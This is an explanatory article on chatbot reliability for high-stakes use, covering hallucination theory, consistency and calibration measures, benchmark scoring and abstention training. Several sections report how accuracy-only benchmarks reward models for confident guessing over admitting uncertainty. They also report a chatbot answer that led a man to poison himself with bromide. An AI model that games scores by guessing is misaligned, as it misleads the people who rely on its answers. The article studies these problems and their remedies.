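# Whether generative chatbots can be made reliable enough for high-stakes use, and how far people and companies have adopted them

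## What reliability, high stakes and adoption mean

Generative chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary written language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among its main rivals. Each is built on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots answer most questions well but get some wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. How much a wrong answer matters depends on what someone does with it.

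Early in 2026 a puzzle spread online: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Opper, a start-up that runs a gateway to many models, put the question once to each of 53 models, and 42 answered "walk". The stakes here are low, since anyone who follows that advice loses only a minute.

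*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a more harmful mistake. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, and for three months ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what ChatGPT wrote. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. Newer chatbots seem to avoid this error. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to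 Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four of them in October 2026, and none repeated it.

The two errors are rather alike, in that each answer fits the words of the question but misses its purpose. Walking makes sense for almost any trip of fifty metres except one to a car wash, and bromide can probably replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. The bromide error is harder for readers to spot, because very few people know what bromide does to the body, while nearly everyone can see what is wrong with walking to a car wash.

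### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The program samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. T is called the "temperature". Raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most probable one.

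The model learns these scores in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that in the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Later stages make it more likely to give answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. But the model still computes how likely a continuation is, and the most likely continuation is often true but can be false.

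*The Model Says Walk* (2026) shows this with the car-wash question. Its experiments varied the distance and measured how strongly each of seven models favoured "walk" or "drive". Six favoured walking at 100 metres, however the question was phrased. In all seven, the preference changed with distance along the same S-shaped curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The need to bring the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so it acted as one factor among several when it should have decided the answer.

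Sampling is the main reason the same question can get different answers. In a companion post, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, Opper's tester reran every model ten times. GPT-5 gave the correct answer, "drive", in seven of its ten runs, which is consistent with a chance of about 70% on each run. Only five models were right every time.

Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the variation in a chatbot's answers. jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab on the problem, and tianpan.co's *Temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) reports the company's test results. In that test, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. The variation arises because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions changes the last digits.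 A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and that changes the text that follows. Engineers can force the model to give the same answer each time, but this does not make the answer more likely to be right. It also slows the model by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

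A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. (OpenAI's definition also includes contradictory statements, according to heise's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea*.) Samaa TV's *OpenAI paper warns of ongoing AI hallucination issues* describes an example in which researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of their team. They got three different titles, all wrong, and when they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates. Many titles would suit a computer scientist about equally well, and sampling picked a new one each time. Some chatbot errors are not hallucinations, such as the answer "Walk", which is bad advice but contains no invented fact.

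### What reliability is made of

Accuracy is the share of answers or tasks that a system gets right. It depends on which questions are asked and how. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical conditions 95% of the time in the lab but less than 35% of the time when people presented the cases in conversation.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition does not yet carry over to agents, meaning language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database, because nobody can list in advance the conditions an agent will meet and people disagree over what counts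 as a failure. Their paper instead takes the concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, and measures each one separately. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "reliability" to mean only repeated success on the same task.

That narrower property is close to consistency, which is whether a system gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two, with the same request and the same policy. For a task with success rate p, they score consistency as (2p − 1)², then average over tasks. An agent that always fails a task scores a perfect 1 on it because the score measures predictability, not success. Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy. If one solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, its consistency is 1, and its owner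 can learn which tasks not to give it. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its consistency is 0.04, and its owner has no such pattern to learn.

Robustness is the ability to cope with small changes, and for chatbots the most important of these is rewording. A robust chatbot treats "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request.

Two further properties concern the confidence a system attaches to its answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches actual success. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A code-review system that is right about only 55% of the bugs it reports with 90% confidence is badly calibrated, and a team that blocks changes based on those reports will block many good ones. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right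 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to check. With good discrimination, an operator can let the most confident answers through and send the rest to a person, or have the system abstain (decline to answer) when unsure.

Severity of harm is how bad the consequences of a failure are. Two file-management agents may each succeed on 80% of tasks, but when they fail, one puts files in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes them. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score because an average over many harmless runs would hide a rare disaster. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion essay, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say roughly that accuracy concerns how often a system fails, and reliability concerns what its failures are like.

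### Repeated tries and long tasks

Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts, and they can differ greatly. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ.

GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly in seven of ten runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of those runs. Of these, 119 include at least one right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 99%, and 35 include only right answers, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29%. Counting this way avoids the bias from putting an observed success rate straight into the formula, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed for pass@k.

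Pass@k, the share of tasks completed in at least one of k attempts, suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests, introduced pass^k, the share completed in all k attempts, for work where each attempt serves a different customer and no one can pick the best attempt. The gap between the two measures persists in recent agents, though not everywhere. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks and all three times on 31%. On another group, GPT-6-astra's two figures were equal.

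Average accuracy alone does not determine pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in eight attempts in a row. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the average mixes tasks that the model nearly always solves with tasks that it nearly always fails.

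The same multiplication applies within a multi-step task. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, a 20-step task succeeds with probability p²⁰. People often count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three and 99.999% is five.

| Success rate per step or answer | Chance that 20 steps all succeed | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 50,000 |
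| 99% | 82% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 99.98% | 10 |

A service that answers a million questions a day at three nines therefore still gives 1,000 wrong answers every day.

The middle column assumes that errors are independent, but real tasks can go better or worse than it suggests. An agent that notices a mistake and repairs it does better. An agent that misreads the request at the start may carry the mistake through every later step, and some systems get worse as a session goes on. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat of 2023, whose behaviour drifted so badly in long conversations that the company capped their length. The right-hand column does not depend on independence, because the average number of errors is the same whether or not they cluster. Clustering does change who receives the errors, since a thousand errors may be unrelated or may be the same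 false claim given to everyone who asked about one drug.

### When the stakes are high

A use is high-stakes if a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, safety, finances or legal position. No single error rate makes a chatbot good enough for all such uses. The expected harm per use is roughly the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody catches, times the harm an uncaught error does. If an uncaught error costs $10 in one use and $100,000 in another, and the same share goes uncaught in both, the second use needs an error rate 10,000 times lower to have the same expected loss. Even that rate is too high when an error can kill someone, because later savings can't make up for a death.

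Whether anybody catches an error depends first on whether people use the system for augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, or for automation, where nobody does. If a chatbot makes a mistake in 1% of its letters and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those mistakes, one bad letter in 1,000 goes out, compared with one in 100 without the reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

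But a reviewer only helps if they can recognize errors. Although the man who ate sodium bromide read the answer before acting on it, which technically makes his case augmentation, he lacked the knowledge to spot the problem, so his reading was not an effective check. The same is probably true of many people who ask a chatbot about law or medicine, since they ask because they do not know the subject.

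A chatbot should be compared with whatever the person would otherwise have used, which may be a specialist, a web search or nothing. People make mistakes too. In Opper's test, only 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive to the car wash. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time is more accurate than a clerk who is right 95% of the time, but less accurate than one who is right 99.9% of the time. The comparison should also cover how widely each mistake is repeated, because different clerks make different mistakes, whereas one popular model can make the same mistake wherever people use it.

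Aviation shows how strict such requirements can be. Its regulators sort failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and require the worst to be the rarest. They aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. This target doesn't convert directly to chatbots, because it is measured in flight hours rather than answers and covers only the worst class of failure. For comparison, a chatbot that answered a million questions a day and caused one catastrophe per billion answers would cause one about every two years and nine months. People disagree about how reliable chatbots must be for high-stakes use.

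### Why adoption figures disagree

Adoption means use of a technology, and it is weak evidence of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely while still unreliable because programmers check their output. Adoption must be measured separately, and published figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

The main reason estimates of how many people use chatbots differ is usually that some count anyone who has ever used one, while others count only regular users. If 60 of 100 adults have tried a chatbot, 30 used one last week and 10 use one every day, adoption could correctly be reported as 60%, 30% or 10%. Estimates also depend on who is surveyed, since a survey of office workers or students will find more use than one of all adults.

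The adoption rate among firms depends heavily on whether each company counts once or in proportion to its size. In an economy with ten companies of 1,000 workers and 90 companies of ten, if only the large ones use chatbots, 10% of companies have adopted the technology, but those companies employ 92% of all workers. Some of those workers may not use it themselves. Many surveys ask whether a company uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or customer support. A company where three people draft advertisements with a chatbot therefore counts the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around agents. Adoption rates are far lower when only use at scale counts, meaning routine use across much of the organisation.

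Each way of measuring adoption adds its own errors. Some survey respondents forget that they used a chatbot, do not realise that a search engine's summary came from a language model, or prefer not to tell an employer. Managers may not know what their staff do on private accounts. Usage logs do not rely on memory, but they usually cover one supplier's product and count accounts rather than people, so a person with two accounts counts twice and a family sharing one counts once. Logs can also include automated traffic from other software.

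## The view that false answers are built into language models

Some critics think that false answers follow from the way language models work. They think better models may give fewer false answers, but never few enough for high-stakes work. The best known of these critics is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who argues mostly from examples. Two groups of computer scientists have also proved theorems that seem to support him, but both theorems are narrower than the titles of their papers suggest.

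### Marcus's argument

Marcus claims that a language model learns which words go together and keeps no record of facts. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (May 2025), he examines the errors in a short biography of the actor Harry Shearer by Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The biography was right that Shearer voiced characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it called him British, which he isn't, and got the bassist's name wrong. Marcus attributes the nationality error to Shearer's name appearing in the same sort of text as the names of many British entertainers, which makes "British actor" a likely continuation. A program with a database could look up his nationality. A language model has nothing to check its sentence against, because it has no database inside it and, Marcus thinks, no "world model",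 meaning an internal picture of people and things and how they relate.

At the time, models hallucinated even when they were given the facts. The same post cites a test in which testers gave models CNN articles and asked 60 questions about them. The models hallucinated at rates between 15% and 60%.

The strength of this view depends on whether people have something that models lack. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, an older reply, suggests that human world models are also messy habits of thought, which approximate a tidy model when they work well. If that is right, people and models differ only in degree, and training could shrink the difference.

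Marcus then argues that a system which has learned patterns without the rule behind them will do well on familiar cases and fail unpredictably on others. He has argued this since 1998, and in Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’* he describes one of his early experiments. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. They could copy some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers all end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a final 1. A person would probably have guessed the rule "repeat the number".

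Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* reports newer evidence from 2025 tests by Apple researchers. The tests used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never. Giving the model the solution procedure did not help. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, so if every move carried the same independent risk of error, 80% success on seven discs would imply about 64% on eight. The extra moves alone therefore do not explain the drop, although a limit on how much text the model can write might.

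Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but answers that we invented computers to avoid exactly such mistakes. Readers commented under the post that other models had solved the puzzle with eight or nine discs. One success is weak evidence that a model is reliable, but it does suggest that one model's failure at a task is a poor basis for predicting that the next model will fail too.

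Developers have mostly responded to such failures by scaling up, with larger models and more training data. If Marcus is right, larger models fail less often because their training data resembles more of the questions people ask, but they still fail on questions far enough from that data. He told Hoffmann that adding data does not solve the core problems. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argues that scaling alone has failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. He also points out that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than some of its predecessors. This shows that newer models aren't always more reliable, but a single model doesn't establish a trend.

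Marcus (2025) concedes that chatbots are useful, predicting in *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come* that many people will use them for brainstorming and first drafts and that "Coders will use them a lot." But he doubts their use where errors matter. In AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, he says there are "too many white-collar jobs where getting the right answer actually matters" for generative AI to replace them. He favors hybrid systems that add symbolic reasoning to neural networks.

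By November 2026, Marcus had softened his view only slightly. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he accepts that there is "an argument that things are improving" but still calls the systems poor at following instructions. Much of his evidence there concerns companies' returns on their spending, which is at best indirect evidence for a technical claim.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

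Marcus also told Hoffmann that generative AI does not work for the formal reasoning that chess requires. This claim is hard to maintain after the results models produced in mathematics in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede list the main ones in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of further solutions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Claude.

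That proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, confirmed the proof within a day. They checked that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that nobody can yet follow the argument as a whole. De Toffoli and Duede object that such a proof gives people no understanding, but their objection concerns its value to mathematicians and doesn't make it less correct.

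No one had proved these results before, so the models can't have copied the proofs from their training data. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing", but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He may be right about this proof, but expert guidance doesn't explain the 377 October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises.

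The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether models are dependable. A writer who got 99.9999% of lines right would still make about 17 mistakes in 17 million lines. A Lean proof can avoid this because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again. As with pass@k, one success among many attempts is enough. Someone who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take usually gets one answer, with nothing to check it. So I think the proofs are strong evidence against the claim that models merely mimic text, but hardly any evidence against the claim that they can't be relied on to check themselves.

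### A proof that every model errs somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no training can remove every error from a language model. They represent the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to each question. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models, in which each stage of a model's training is a separate entry, along with every entry's answer to every question. In this small example, all the answers are numbers.

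| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **7** | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 7 | **4** | 5 |
| Model C | 1 | 2 | **9** |
| Truth | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The bottom row adds one to each answer on the diagonal. If that row gives the correct answers, model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The full table is infinite, but the same rule makes every model in it wrong on at least one question. A variant of the rule makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes the later stages of each model's training. Asking a model to check its own work doesn't help either, because the model and its check together form another program, and the same argument applies to it.

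The theorem is sound, but it does not give an error rate. Its proof defines the correct answers specifically so that the models will get some wrong, and nothing connects those answers to drug doses or case law. The theorem is also not particular to language models. It applies to any program that always gives an answer, including the software in a pocket calculator, which people trust because it is right about the questions they ask.

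Xu and colleagues identify some concrete tasks that current models must fail at, such as listing every string of 50 characters that uses only two letters. There are about 10¹⁵ of these, far more than a model has time to write. But a chatbot that invents someone's birthday has not run out of computing time, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover errors on problems within a model's abilities. The theorem also does not cover models that refuse every question, which never hallucinate, or models that can consult outside sources. They conclude that language models can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids or human control, which may be good advice but doesn't follow from the theorem.

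*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still give wrong answers very rarely in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and all the others wrongly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user gets a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

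Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask, there is a training method that makes the chance of error as small as one likes, given enough of people's questions with correct answers. The method in the proof memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything new. This needs an impractical amount of data, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 letters and spaces. They accept this and do not recommend the method. They argue that when a chatbot errs too often, the cause is its data or its algorithms, not diagonalisation. That answers Xu and colleagues, but it gives no reason to think that any real chatbot's errors are negligible.

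### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a rate of hallucination. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

The rate depends on how many true statements are missing from the training data. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, now called the Good–Turing estimate. The share of new observations that will be of a kind not seen before is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose the training data contain a million true statements about lunches. Of these, 500,000 appear once, and the rest are 100,000 statements that appear five times each. If someone removes one of the million at random, there is a 50% chance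 that no copy of it remains. By the same reasoning, about half of the next true statements from the same source will be new to the model.

Calibration here means that a model produces statements about as often, on average, as they occur in real text, not that the confidence it reports is accurate. At least about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunch must therefore be ones that weren't in its training data. The model can't distinguish true new statements from false ones, and for every true one there are a great many plausible false ones that name a different sandwich or café, so nearly all the new statements it produces are false.

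The simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact and no errors. If there are ten million true lunch facts and a trillion plausible false ones, the last two terms are 0.003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49% of its statements about lunches.

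This version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in real text. The assumption fails for people with regular eating habits, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Without the part about how common the statements are, the third term also grows with n. In the lunch example it would rise from 0.003 to 3,000, making the bound uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) also notes this dependence on the size of the training data and derives complementary lower bounds. The formula does not directly give a chatbot's error rate either. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to estimate how strongly each term affects hallucination and found that the effects varied considerably with the model and the data.

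The theorem supports Marcus's argument about scale, at least for arbitrary facts. In many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows, so more data does not necessarily lower the bound. But the theorem does not support his explanation of fake citations, which he attributes to the same word statistics as the Shearer biography. Most papers appear in several places, such as reference lists, indexes and their authors' websites. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suspect other causes, such as limited capacity. In high-stakes use, a chatbot is probably more reliable on the standard dose of a common drug than on a side effect described in only one case report.

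The bound also applies only to a model that produces statements as often as they occur in its training text. A model that repeated only the lunches it had seen would never hallucinate about lunch. Its miscalibration would be 0.5, because it would give all its probability to statements that make up half of real text, and the bound would then no longer require any hallucination. A model that answered "I don't know" about unfamiliar lunches would avoid the bound in the same way, because people seldom write that they don't know what someone had for lunch. Such a model could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense.

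Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. It describes the first stage of training, and later stages can reduce false statements while making the model somewhat less calibrated. In a follow-up paper with colleagues at OpenAI, they argue that hallucinations persist partly because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

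## The view that better training can make false answers rare

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the follow-up paper OpenAI released in September 2025, sets out the case that developers can train most false answers away. The proof by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, like the earlier one, covers only the first stage of training. They argue that a finished chatbot can avoid false answers by saying "I don't know" when unsure. Its usefulness then depends largely on how many questions it can still answer without guessing.

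### Where the errors come from

The paper starts from a job that is easier than writing, which is to look at a finished statement and judge whether it is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from real text and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are N plausible false statements, the model "accepts" a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/N. Kalai and colleagues prove that

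rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of the test misjudged − (true statements ÷ false ones) − miscalibration

A model can misjudge statements in two ways, and both lead it to write false ones. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/N, so it will sometimes write the statement. It can also reject true statements. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up a tenth of real text. If the model is calibrated, statements it rejects also make up a tenth of its output. Few of these are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/N, so nearly all of that tenth is false.

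If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false, including the true one. It therefore gets the false half of the test right and the true half wrong. By the formula, at least 99.7% of the birthdays it states for this person will be false, the same rate as blind guessing.

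The earlier bound for facts that appear only once is a special case of this result, which also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model probably received the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and found one D. A better model can therefore remove counting errors, but no model can work out a birthday it was never given.

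### Why later training leaves them in place

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about such birthdays. Kalai and colleagues think it does so too little because of how developers test models. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

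The argument assumes that developers choose training methods that raise their published benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Benchmarks affect models more directly when developers train on the questions themselves. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When developers use it for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, a wrong number and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing.

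OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half the questions. As a result, it gave two fewer right answers per hundred questions than o4-mini, but also 49 fewer wrong ones. That puts o4-mini ahead on accuracy, even though only 24% of its answers were right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

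### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for errors. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering helps only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline.

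| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% sure | At 80% sure | At 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row shows ordinary marking, under which any guess is worth making. With t = 0.75, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA answers would have scored −56 points per hundred questions and o4-mini's −201. Even the more careful model would have scored higher by declining every question, although nobody had told either model about a penalty.

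Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT once did it. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence threshold in the question and adding the rule to the benchmarks people already follow, since a separate hallucination test would carry little weight beside them. If the threshold is hidden, a bold model scores best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty. If the question states it, one model can do well under either penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. The threshold can also reflect the stakes. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.99. They regard penalties that match real harm as ideal but impractical for benchmarks, because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

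### How far scoring has changed

Georgia Tech announced a later version of the paper, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. By then at least one prominent ranking had adopted a mild form of the idea. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that originally had 6,000 factual questions. Its main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and gives declined questions zero, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

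On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which model ranks first depends on whether the score penalizes wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, by 54 to 46, because it gives far fewer wrong answers.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also change how models rank. Among the older results that VentureBeat reports, Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, although it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10. With t = 0.75, Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher, at about −56 against −67 for Gemini 3 Pro.

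Artificial Analysis also counts these results in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one ranking. Version 4 gave accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience a weight of 6.25% each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that version 5.0.1 gives more weight to accuracy, at 10%, than to avoiding hallucination, at 5%. Under those weights, a model that gets half the questions right and answers a fifth of the rest wrongly can expect a guess to raise its score if it is more than about 56% sure of the answer. Several other parts of the index count only right answers.

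In a separate legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any piece of work that contains a material hallucination, even if the rest is good. But a model that declines the whole task presumably gets zero too.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* still argued in September 2026 that the dominant benchmarks don't reward abstaining. But its four examples date from 2019 to 2021, and none is in the current index. In 2025, OpenAI's written rules for its models already ranked admitting uncertainty above making a confident error. It is unclear whether any large laboratory now scores its own models against stated thresholds.

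### Teaching a model to decline

Under a better scoring rule, a model can score higher by declining some questions, but it still has to learn when to decline. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this to small open models. In their early experiments, they trained each of three models once with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and once with a penalty for errors, then scored both versions with the penalty on two sets of questions. The models trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, though they had the advantage of being scored by the rule they were trained on. Five of their six scores were still below zero, the score for never answering.

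The main experiment used the model Qwen3-14B and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When the model was only told the threshold, it answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. After reinforcement learning, four versions of the model answered between 28% and 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of those wrong. Training made the model more cautious, but the average scores stayed close to zero, and repeated runs varied too much to show which training method worked best.

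One difficulty is that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to say "I don't know" if the model never tries it, even when doing so would score better. The model tries a question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the others. If every attempt is an answer, a larger penalty in this scheme lowers all the scores equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

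Terven and colleagues got a clearer gain by training a separate component to judge the model's answers, without changing the model itself. They compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence, adjusted to match how often the model had been right in the past. On TriviaQA, the component let through answers to 31% of the questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it let through fewer than 10%, and automatic marking counted 43% of those as wrong. Some of these were marking errors, since a human review of 150 responses from both sets found 40 correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected. Even after the corrections, the NQ-Open score was slightly below zero.

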